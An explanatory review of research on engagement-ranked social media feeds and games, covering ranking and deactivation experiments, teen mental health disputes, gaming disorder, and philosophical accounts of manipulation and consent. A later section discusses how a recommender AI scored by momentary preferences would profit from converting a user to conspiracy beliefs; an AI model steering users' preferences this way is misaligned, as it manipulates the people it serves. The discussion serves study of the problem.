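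| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 X users, 7 weeks | Ranked with chronological | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative; no change in polarisation | +0.14 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 X users, 7 weeks | Chronological with ranked | No significant change in opinions or polarisation | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 10 days | Fewer or more hostile posts with normal feed | Warmth to other party +2.1 or −2.5 degrees | No significant change in 2024 version; small fall reported later |
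| Northwestern University | 2,000 Bluesky users, 8 weeks | Engagement ranking with chronological and less toxic feeds | Outrage and political content +37% before election, nearly +80% after, against chronological | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Epstein and colleagues (audit) | 715 X users, one snapshot each | Users' values with values the feed promotes | Correlation −0.15 | Likes and reposts matched values better than replies did |
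| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, 6 months | Five new rankings with normal feeds | Polarisation −0.027 SD; experience −0.038 SD | Facebook −22, Reddit −12, X +19 seconds a day |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, 6 weeks | Toxic posts hidden with normal feeds | Users' own posts less toxic | Fell |

(SD stands for standard deviation.)

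### Why the results differ

Ranking changes what people see much more than what they think. Piccardi's browser extension cut the hostile posts people saw by 91%, but feelings towards the other party changed by only two degrees on a 100-degree feeling thermometer. Such a small change isn't surprising, since those posts were only a tenth of the feed on one website, and family, work and television also influence people's views. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed views on current events but not polarisation, possibly because opinions about something like a recent court case are less settled than feelings about the parties, which have usually built up over many years.

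The results also depend on when people are asked. Milli's team asked people about their feelings immediately after each tweet and found more dislike of the other party, while Gauthier's team asked after seven weeks and found no such change. Both findings could be right if most of the irritation from a single post wears off, as the anger and sadness in Piccardi's experiment seem to have done.

A chronological feed is also not a fully neutral comparison, because it still includes the accounts that people found through the ranking in earlier years. It can contain plenty of hostile posts if a person follows angry people. Martin Saveski, who co-led Piccardi's study, told the University of Washington that earlier experiments changed broad features of the feed, whereas his team singled out the posts likely to polarise. That may be why a week of re-ranking affected polarisation when three months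 of a chronological feed did not.

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so politicians and others with popular accounts went on writing for the usual ranking. When Facebook began to reward comments and reshares in 2018, European parties said the change pushed them towards attacks. An experiment on individual users would have missed most of that effect, because both groups would have seen posts by the same angrier politicians. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform used them for everybody, since writers would then have a reason to be constructive. But writers might learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, as YouTube's uploaders did with thumbnails, and the benefit could shrink. Stray and colleagues also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

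Platforms differ too, and the same platform changes over time. An algorithm that favours conservative activists on X would have fewer of them to promote on Bluesky. The studies of X and Twitter all collected their data before X replaced its ranking system in January 2026 and then repeatedly changed the new system's weights, so their results may not hold for X's current feed.

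## Are people better off using social media and games less?

In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, five new ways of ranking posts did not improve people's wellbeing. Economists have instead paid people to leave a platform altogether and checked whether they felt better.

### Paying people to quit

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known early experiment. In autumn 2018, the researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. They randomly divided those who wanted less than $102 into a group that was paid $102 to deactivate and a control group that wasn't.

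Taking a break from Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing, measured by questions on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. About 80% agreed that the break had been good for them. Several weeks after it ended, those who took it were using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

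Participants still wanted a lot of money to stay off Facebook. The median price for the first four weeks was $100, and going without it lowered the price of another four weeks by at most 14%. Allcott and colleagues did not claim to know whether the survey answers or the prices better measured welfare.

Two of the same economists helped run a far larger experiment before the 2020 American election, in the collaboration with Meta that also tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. About a quarter were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had recently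 felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. The average change was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", with everyone else's answers staying the same.

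The table shows how far each effect would move someone who started in the middle of the population, if wellbeing followed a bell curve.

| Change | Improvement (standard deviations) | Person in the middle would now be above |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 | 51.6% of people |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 | 52.4% |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 | 53.6% |
| Leaving Instagram, women aged 18–24, 2020 | 0.111 | 54.4% |
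| Average psychological intervention, such as mindfulness training | 0.27 | 60.6% |

The result for young women fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so the finding needs to be replicated. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited most.

Participants who left Facebook or Instagram mostly switched to other apps. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day and spent all of that time on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. The Instagram experiment therefore mainly compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about the effects of reducing screen time.

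Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and anyone who would have found it very hard to leave probably asked for more money than the researchers would pay. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, which may have influenced what they reported.

Smaller trials tend to find larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined 35 experiments in which mostly college-age people cut back on social media or quit it, usually for one to three weeks. Symptoms of depression improved by 0.22 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.19 and general wellbeing by 0.36. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) also pooled randomised trials and found a benefit, but it was so small that they saw only weak support for restricting use.

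The 35 trials averaged about 200 participants each, while more than 31,000 people finished the 2020 experiment. Small trials are more likely to be published if they find an effect, which would inflate the average benefit. However, some of them restricted every platform at once, which should produce a larger benefit because people couldn't switch apps. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025) found that breaks had to last at least a week to help. Together, the trials suggest that a typical adult who takes a few weeks off social media will feel slightly better.

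### Wanting everybody to leave

The participants in 2018 put a price on leaving Facebook while their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would want if everybody left together.

The students first said how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw an offer at random, and that a student would get it only if it was at least the amount she had asked for. A student willing to leave for $50 gains nothing by asking for $80 and might miss an offer of $60.

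The students then named a price for leaving if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to leave in exchange for money. Finally, they said whether they would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all the participants, including themselves, taken off the platform. The researchers said they would carry out this mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

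| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leaving after others have been asked to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everybody leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These figures are averages. In the last situation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something to be rid of the platform, though most of them would want compensation if they alone had to leave it.

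The answers are consistent if being left out is worse than taking part. Let $u(1,X)$ be the value to a student of using the app when a share $X$ of other students use it, and $u(0,X)$ the value of staying off it. The usual measure of what the app is worth to her is

$$u(1,X) - u(0,X)$$

This compares using the app with being the one person who doesn't. The value to her of the app existing at all is

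$$u(1,X) - u(0,0)$$

where $u(0,0)$, her situation if nobody used it, counts as zero. For TikTok, the second figure is −$24 and the first is $55, so $u(0,X)$ must be −$79. The average user would lose $24 by being on TikTok with everybody else and $79 by being off it alone, so she stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap.

Using people's choices to judge whether they are better off gives the wrong answer here, even if they choose perfectly. The 2018 participants may have wanted $100 to stay off Facebook partly because their friends were still on it.

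Students who wished a platform didn't exist might have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. To check, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with map apps, and students put a positive value on those existing. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because few people disapprove of how others use maps. When students were asked why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, their most common answer was fear of missing out.

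The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. The prices make TikTok look worse than Instagram, but when students were asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and college students have unusually dense social lives, so the figures may not hold for other users. Students who thought the mass deactivation was more likely to happen were willing to pay more for it, which suggests that doubts about whether it would happen made the estimates too low.

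### The dispute over teenagers

Rates of depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers rose in many Western countries during the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) divide the resulting debate into two questions, and argue both that social media is not safe for adolescents now and that its spread was a substantial cause of the rise.

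Some of Haidt and Rausch's evidence is about direct harms. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents have experiences like this every year.

Other evidence concerns gradual effects on mood. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, 25% of girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50% said it harmed their sleep. In Haidt and Rausch's own poll, nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never been invented, compared with 15% for YouTube. This evidence is weaker than the reports of sexual advances, because a girl knows whether a stranger propositioned her but can't know how anxious she would have been if she had never joined Instagram.

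In the same Pew survey, 74% of teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch reply that many teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too, and that a product is unsafe if it harms a substantial share of its users. That is a reasonable standard for safety, but whether teenagers are better off overall also depends on the benefits.

*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that social media makes teenagers feel worse. Much of the research shows only that teenagers who use social media more tend to feel worse. Unhappy teenagers may go online more, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both. Teenagers are also poor at estimating their own screen time. Studies that follow them for longer generally find small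 or mixed effects.

The 2020 deactivation experiment gives this doubt some support. When Allcott and colleagues analysed their data using non-experimental methods, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes showing a benefit where the experiment showed a harm, or the reverse. This weakens correlations as evidence for either side, including the small ones that sceptics cite as reassurance.

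Official bodies have also disagreed. In 2023 the US Surgeon General's office called for limits on children's access, saying there was not enough evidence that the platforms were safe. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not show social media causing changes in adolescent health across the population, and advised caution about such limits. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that these reports and those of the American Psychological Association had less than 1% of their sources in common. Both conclusions can be true, and the two bodies mainly differ over whether platforms should have to be shown to be safe or their critics should have to show harm.

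#### Experiments with the wrong people

Hardly any randomised trials have involved young teenagers. Lind, Schueller and Odgers reviewed 40 experiments on restricting social media and found none with participants under 16, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*. The restrictions lasted about 16 days on average. Eight experiments found no effect, and in eight others people felt worse in some way, for example lonelier. These results are compatible with the average benefit in the meta-analyses, but they suggest that quitting doesn't suit everybody. Any benefits tended to be larger for older people.

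Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* quotes the lawyer Paloma Llaneza, who points out that Odgers sits on an advisory committee for YouTube and that the other two have ties to digital health companies. These ties are relevant, but the participants' ages are easy to check. One exception is a small British pilot, *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence*, which tested a 21-day break in a trial of 82 adolescents aged 13 to 18.

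Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss much of what critics of social media are worried about. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, describes three gaps:

- **Quitting and joining:** a girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may go on doing so after she quits, so quitting could do little good even if joining did a lot of harm.
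- **Weeks and years:** a three-week break may be too short to undo habits formed over years, though its benefits could also wear off with time.
- **One person and everybody:** a teenager who quits alone still lives among classmates who arrange their social lives online.

The students' willingness to pay for everybody to leave is evidence that the last gap is real. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 comes closer to what Felton has in mind, because whole campuses gained access at different times. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This effect is small, though larger than the one in the 2020 experiment, and it concerns young adults using a very different product from today's social media.

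Felton's argument shows that small effects in short trials don't rule out large effects on a generation. It gives no reason to believe the large effects exist, and he doesn't claim it does.

In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from having social media accounts. Surveys after three months showed no change in adolescents' sleep or mental health, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia’s Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution*. This is weak evidence about life without social media, because ScienceBlog reports that close to 70% of under-16s' accounts were still active at that point.

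The British government had 309 families restrict social media for teenagers aged 13 to 17 for a month, through a daily limit of 15 minutes per app, an overnight curfew or removing apps entirely. DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes interviews before and after, which can show how families coped but can't establish what the restrictions caused. Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial* describes plans for a better test, which will recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and have some of them use an app that limits their social media. The full launch is due in autumn 2026.

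#### What the companies found

Lawsuits have revealed some of the companies' own research. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a court filing described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filing alleges that Meta halted the work and blamed the results on bad publicity about the company, while an employee insisted privately that they were valid. HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression* reports that Meta says it stopped the study because its methods were flawed.

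This study is fairly ordinary, as it relied on a week's break and self-reported moods, and its result agrees with what academics had published the year before. It is more useful as evidence of Meta's conduct than of Facebook's effects.

Haidt and Rausch also cite internal TikTok research, disclosed in a Nebraska lawsuit, in which users said the app made them lose sleep and miss deadlines. Every participant found it especially hard to manage their time on TikTok. These interviews can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that the company had heard about it from its own users.

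### Games and the people who play them

Some studies of games have used records of how long people actually played. *Video Game Play Is Positively Correlated with Well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) combined companies' records with surveys of 3,274 players of Animal Crossing: New Horizons (a gentle game about island life) and a Plants vs. Zombies shooting game. People who had played more felt slightly better, but this could be because people play more when life is going well.

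*Time Spent Playing Video Games Is Unlikely to Impact Well-being* (Vuorre et al., 2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks. Playing more or less than usual made almost no difference to how people felt later. The researchers estimated that a typical player would have to play ten more hours a day than usual to notice a change. Players' motives mattered more than their hours, and those who played because they enjoyed it tended to feel better than those who felt they had to. This is a reason to be wary of daily rewards that players compare to chores.

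Consoles were scarce in Japan during the pandemic, so shops sold the Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 by lottery, which created something close to an experiment. *Causal Effect of Video Gaming on Mental Well-being in Japan* (Egami et al., 2024) compared winners with losers and found that owning a console improved mental wellbeing. The entrants badly wanted a console and had little else to do at the time, but the result still counts against the idea that gaming is generally bad for people.

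#### Gaming disorder

A few people can have serious problems even when the average effect is close to zero. The World Health Organization's current manual of diseases, ICD-11, includes gaming disorder. A person with the disorder can't control their gaming, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair their life and normally lasts at least a year, so long hours alone are not enough for a diagnosis.

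Estimates of how many people have gaming disorder vary. In *Global Prevalence of Gaming Disorder*, Stevens and colleagues (2021) combined 53 studies and got an estimate of about 3%, or 2% when they used only the studies with better samples. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) used criteria proposed by the American Psychiatric Association and estimated that between 0.3% and 1% of the general population have it.

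Most of these figures come from questionnaires, which can easily overstate how common a rare condition is. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disorder, a questionnaire that correctly identifies nine of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else will flag about 39 people, 30 of whom don't have it. The survey would then report a rate of 3.9% when the true rate is 1%. For the same reason, the Austrian pupils who screened positive for gaming disorder did not necessarily have it.

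Some researchers object to the diagnosis of gaming disorder itself. *Scholars' Open Debate Paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder Proposal* (Aarseth et al., 2017) argued that the research behind it was poor and that its criteria leaned too heavily on those for drugs and gambling. Many happy people think about their hobby all day, so thinking about games all day is a weaker warning sign than thinking about heroin all day. The paper also warned that the diagnosis would stigmatise healthy players. Another objection is that some people play constantly because they are depressed, so treating their gaming may leave the depression untreated.

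Supporters of the gaming disorder diagnosis reply that some patients do lose control of their gaming and need a diagnosis to get treatment. Requiring serious impairment also addresses most of the worry that hobbyists will be misdiagnosed, provided that doctors apply the requirement. But it doesn't help them tell whether a patient's gaming or depression came first.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

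Economists and doctors define addiction differently. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used the economic definition for their phone experiment, which is habit combined with imperfect self-control. Many people who meet that definition hold down jobs, sleep enough and only wish they had spent less of the evening on Instagram.

In the medical sense, addiction implies a condition that damages a person's life. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece against the lawsuits, quotes the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks the word may fit a small number of people who can't stop using social media despite severe harm, but not the vast majority of users. She adds that calling everybody addicted makes it harder to hold companies responsible for the people they harm most, so her view is as inconvenient for the companies as for their critics.

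Gaming addiction has an official medical definition, which applies to a few per cent of people at most. Social media addiction has no equivalent diagnosis, although some people clearly have a similar problem. For nearly everybody else, "habit" is a better word than "addiction" for their use of either product, and they can still complain that a company has made the habit harder to control.

### Blaming the product or the ranking

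Nearly all these studies compare using a product with using it less, or not at all. A woman who leaves Instagram gives up its ranking of posts, her friends' photos, the ads, the notifications and the chance to post. If she feels better, losing any of these could be the reason. The ranking might even have been helping her by hiding the worst posts.

Facebook's arrival at American colleges worsened students' mental health. The site had no news feed at the time, so a ranking algorithm can't have been responsible. Students comparing themselves with one another may have been enough to cause the harm.

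Studies of people leaving an app can also miss harm that ranking causes. When people left Instagram in 2020, they moved to other apps, many of which also rank by predicted engagement. If ranking made all these apps equally harmful, switching between them would have shown no effect. Similarly, the logs of hours spent in Animal Crossing don't measure how matchmaking or random rewards affect people in other games.

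Separating these causes means changing one feature while people keep using the product. The experiments with re-ranked feeds did this for political and toxic posts, and found at most brief effects on mood. They didn't test posts about bodies, wealth or popularity, which are closer to what worries parents of teenage girls. Notifications are another possible cause. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who reported a problem with Facebook received 27.4% more notifications than others, though heavy users would get more of them anyway. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes a more direct approach, a randomised experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. It let them keep their social media apps but made them decide, when they opened one, whether they really wanted to.

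## Is this influence manipulation, and have users agreed to it?

Studies of wellbeing can't settle whether the way feeds and games influence their users is acceptable, because an influence can be manipulative without doing measurable harm. Many philosophers consider manipulation wrong unless something excuses or outweighs it. A woman whose friend tricks her into leaving a bad job, for example, can fairly complain about the trick even if she is glad to have left.

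Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about how to define manipulation, so this section applies their definitions to the same three cases. In the first, a feed that ranks posts by predicted replies shows a dog owner a sneering remark about dog owners. In the second, a game that picks opponents to stop people quitting matches Ana, who has just lost twice, with Cal, a weaker player. In the third, Eva has lost five matches in a row, and the game offers her a sword at half price for the next fifteen minutes because its model predicts that players buy more after a losing streak. Companies do tailor offers to players, but the timing of this one is hypothetical.

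### Four definitions and three cases

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily find out. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to Eva's case, a psychiatrist advertises to people thought to be depressed, at the hours when they feel worst.

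On a second approach, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal messages, since the dog owner thinks about her reply and Eva thinks about the sword. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), has proposed a broader version in which manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement.

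*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists four things to check for, without committing to one definition of manipulation. A system has an incentive if influencing people raises its reward in training. It has intent if it reliably acts on that incentive, as though it were planning how its behaviour serves its goal. Intent in this sense implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. The influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of what the system is doing to them, and harmful if they would have been better off without it.

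Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do it. On this account, a car salesman who would use facts or flattery, whichever sold the car, is manipulative even if the customer sees what he is doing.

| | Feed ranked by replies | Match arranged for Ana | Offer after five losses |
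|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, unless the game explains the timing |
| Induced mistake | Depends on the post | Yes, if she thinks the match was fair | Yes, if frustration clouds her judgement |
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | To get replies, but not to anger her | To keep her playing | To sell while she is losing |
| Covertness | Partial | High | Partial |
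| Harm | Varies | Little to Ana | The price, if she regrets buying |
| Careless influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ana's match is the clearest case. She can't see why she got that opponent, and she probably takes the win as proof of her skill. These definitions barely cover Cal, though, because the software isn't designed to change any of his decisions.

The definitions differ most on the offer. Suppose the company tells Eva that its game shows discounts after losing streaks because frustrated players buy more. The influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion if she knowingly goes along with it. On Noggle's account it may still be manipulation, because Eva can understand what the game is doing and still buy something against her better judgement. Klenk gives the example of Marianne, a moderate Republican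 who becomes more resentful even though she knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her and believes the algorithm favours emotional posts. Klenk also warns that defining manipulation as hidden makes educating users the obvious remedy, when restraining the companies might be better.

The feed is harder to judge. Many people know that feeds favour posts that draw reactions, and X publishes its weights, though few users will have read them. Whether the dog owner makes a mistake depends on the post. If it announces a plan to ban dogs from her local park, anger and a reply are both sensible. A score based on predicted replies does not distinguish that post from the sneer, so a feed that informs her about the plan may also manipulate her with the sneer.

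### Manipulation without a manipulator

Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, and it is often unclear who has one. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, notes that philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, that each employee may be able to say honestly that they never meant to undermine anyone's judgement, and that attributing intentions to the algorithm is even more controversial. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, did say that its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". But Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* points out that even an intention like that is only tenuously connected to the effect on any particular user.

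Graff discusses a test for manipulation by Pepp and colleagues that doesn't require an intention. Something a person or machine does counts as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in that way is part of why it happens. Suppose a friend forwards the sneering remark to the dog owner because he thinks she should know about it. She gets just as angry, but her anger isn't why he sent it. But the feed showed it to her because posts like that get replies from people like her. A pop-up chosen through A/B testing can meet the condition too. If a company keeps it because it raised sales, that effect explains why it is there, even if nobody knows how it works.

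This test can't be the whole definition, because a feed full of well-loved garden photographs also passes it. Something also has to be wrong with the influence, such as the mistakes that Noggle's account describes. Graff also worries that nobody can fully explain why a neural network chose a particular post, and therefore proposes judging the risk. Under this proposal, an influence is wrong if it predictably endangers people's ability to run their own lives and the company could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. Similarly, a landlord who knowingly exposes his tenants to asbestos has wronged them before anybody falls ill, whatever he intended.

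This fits unsupervised influence well, because the accusation is that the company failed to check. But the accusation needs evidence that the risk is real, and Graff leaves a thorough review of that evidence to later work.

### What users have agreed to

People choose to install these products and accept terms of service when they do. Consent can make an influence acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to influence her to learn more mathematics. She knows how it will influence her and wants that influence.

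Accepting terms of service gives a much vaguer permission. It might allow a company to rank posts in some way, just as buying a newspaper means accepting that an editor will choose the front page. It probably doesn't authorise Eva's offer unless the terms describe that kind of timing. What people agreed to also keeps changing, as X's weights did in 2026. Susser and colleagues add that telling people they are being manipulated doesn't neutralise the manipulation, because they would also need to understand who is manipulating them, how and why.

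Patients can reasonably agree to operations they don't fully understand because surgeons have a duty to act in their interests. A company that decides the details of a feed or game by measuring engagement hasn't made that commitment to its users, so they have less reason to leave those details to it.

Leaving a default in place is weaker evidence of consent, because people often do so out of inertia or without knowing there is an alternative. Some people who stay on X's ranked feed may have tried both feeds and preferred the ranked one, but others have probably never looked at the setting.

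Continuing to scroll is even weaker evidence that users have agreed to the influence, because the feed was optimised to keep them scrolling. If scrolling counted as agreement, users would count as agreeing to any influence that was effective enough. Returning the next morning is stronger evidence, because the user has had a break and remembers the night before. But users can only agree to what they know about, and Ana may return to the game for years without suspecting that it arranged some of her wins.

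An off switch makes a difference if people know what it turns off, can find it easily and don't lose anything else by using it. If Ana could turn off this kind of matchmaking and chose to leave it on, she would have little to complain about. Her choice wouldn't cover Cal, who would need a switch of his own. Switching something off also doesn't undo its earlier effects. People who left X's ranked feed still followed the accounts it had led them to. A student whose friends are all on an app can escape its feed by deleting the app, but would lose far more than the feed.

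### Shops and newspapers do it too

Companies can reply that people have always chosen from what somebody else put in front of them. Newspaper editors put murders on the front page, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) points out that people rely on recommendations for books, restaurants, universities and careers. He argues that recommender systems frustrate some of their users' deeper wishes but can also help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often, and if all of these practices count as manipulation, calling something manipulative is no longer much of a criticism.

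Users often value the results as well. The online shoppers who saw personalised rankings returned fewer of their purchases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Phillips, who accepted that some advertising is manipulative but collected a large body of evidence that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its power. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship.

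Another objection is that calling this influence manipulation is paternalistic. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales techniques as manipulative, Sarah Skwire accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". A nurse who watches street fights for an hour after a night shift, or spends $20 on a virtual sword, may know exactly what she is doing. Critics shouldn't assume she was tricked just because they wouldn't make the same choice.

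The encyclopedia's answer to the first of these arguments is that people are responsible for the influence they exert on purpose, even though some influence is unavoidable. In its example, Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded train, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for the interview.

The companies that run feeds and games also know more about each user than most shops know about each customer. A supermarket puts the same chocolate by the till for everybody, while the company running the game knows that Eva has just lost five times. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or "defeated". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but according to Susser and colleagues, it did not deny that it could.

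Eva, meanwhile, knows very little about the company. She sees one offer, while the company has seen how a great many players responded to different ones. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger want companies, rather than users, to bear the burden of proving whether a design exploits this gap.

Scale makes supervision harder. A shop manager who sees an assistant pressing a confused customer to buy something can step in. Carroll and colleagues cite Willis, who argues that companies generate so many personalised versions of their marketing that they may be unable to monitor them all or reconstruct them afterwards.

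These replies show that feeds and games differ from shops, but they don't answer the charge of paternalism. A critic can answer it by objecting to how users are influenced without criticising what they choose. Even if Eva was right to want a sword, the critic can object that the offer was held back until she was miserable. Susser and colleagues similarly argue that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it damages people's decision-making. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit disappears overnight. He would be happy, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Their argument counts against secretly steering people to bed earlier as well as secretly keeping them up, though they accept that the benefits can sometimes outweigh the harm.

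### When the system changes what people want

Respecting people's own judgement is harder if a recommender changes what they want, because their earlier and later judgements may conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for what an AI system should aim for in this situation and finds serious problems with all of them.

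In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him one, he will become a believer and want more. If the system is scored by what Bob wants at each moment, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so over three or more rounds the system scores highest by converting him. Scoring it by his final view is even worse, because the system can then change him in any way that leaves him pleased at the end.

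Going by Bob's earlier view protects him in this case. But if he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him believing and pull him back if he began to doubt. Earlier preferences can also be a poor guide to what a person will want later. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to be a poet after he had come to hate it.

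A third possibility is to go by what people want on reflection. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes acts on his deeper wishes when he quits. This test can favour either the earlier or the later view, depending on which the person endorses after thinking about it. But influence can shape reflection too. Graff mentions a well-known example of a wife who willingly puts her husband's interests first because her upbringing taught her to. Years of using a feed might likewise affect what someone admires as well as what she clicks on.

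Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that allows an influence only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rule would permit a language course that the student wanted beforehand and was glad of afterwards. In Bob's case, the two versions of him disagree, so the system would have to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story can change people's verdict even when the numbers stay the same. If the system had introduced Bob to opera, which he expected to hate, many people would be glad that it had persisted. So knowing what Bob wanted before and after isn't enough to judge the influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral preferences and argues that AI developers need to understand what caused them. There is good reason to respect Bob's new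 tastes if he could see where the feed was taking him and could easily have stopped. But if the feed worked only because he was lonely and didn't notice what it was doing, his satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence that it treated him well.

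## Can feeds and games be optimised for users' interests instead?

Large platforms have for years ranked content for other aims besides engagement. Staff from seven of them spent a day with academics comparing what they had learned. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents the conclusions alongside the public evidence its authors could find, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

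People tend to use social media less when feeds aren't ranked by engagement, which explains why companies don't just drop it. In the 2020 experiments with chronological feeds, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Most alternatives therefore keep the engagement predictions and add something to them.

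### Surveys and quality ratings

A company can add two terms to the usual weighted sum:

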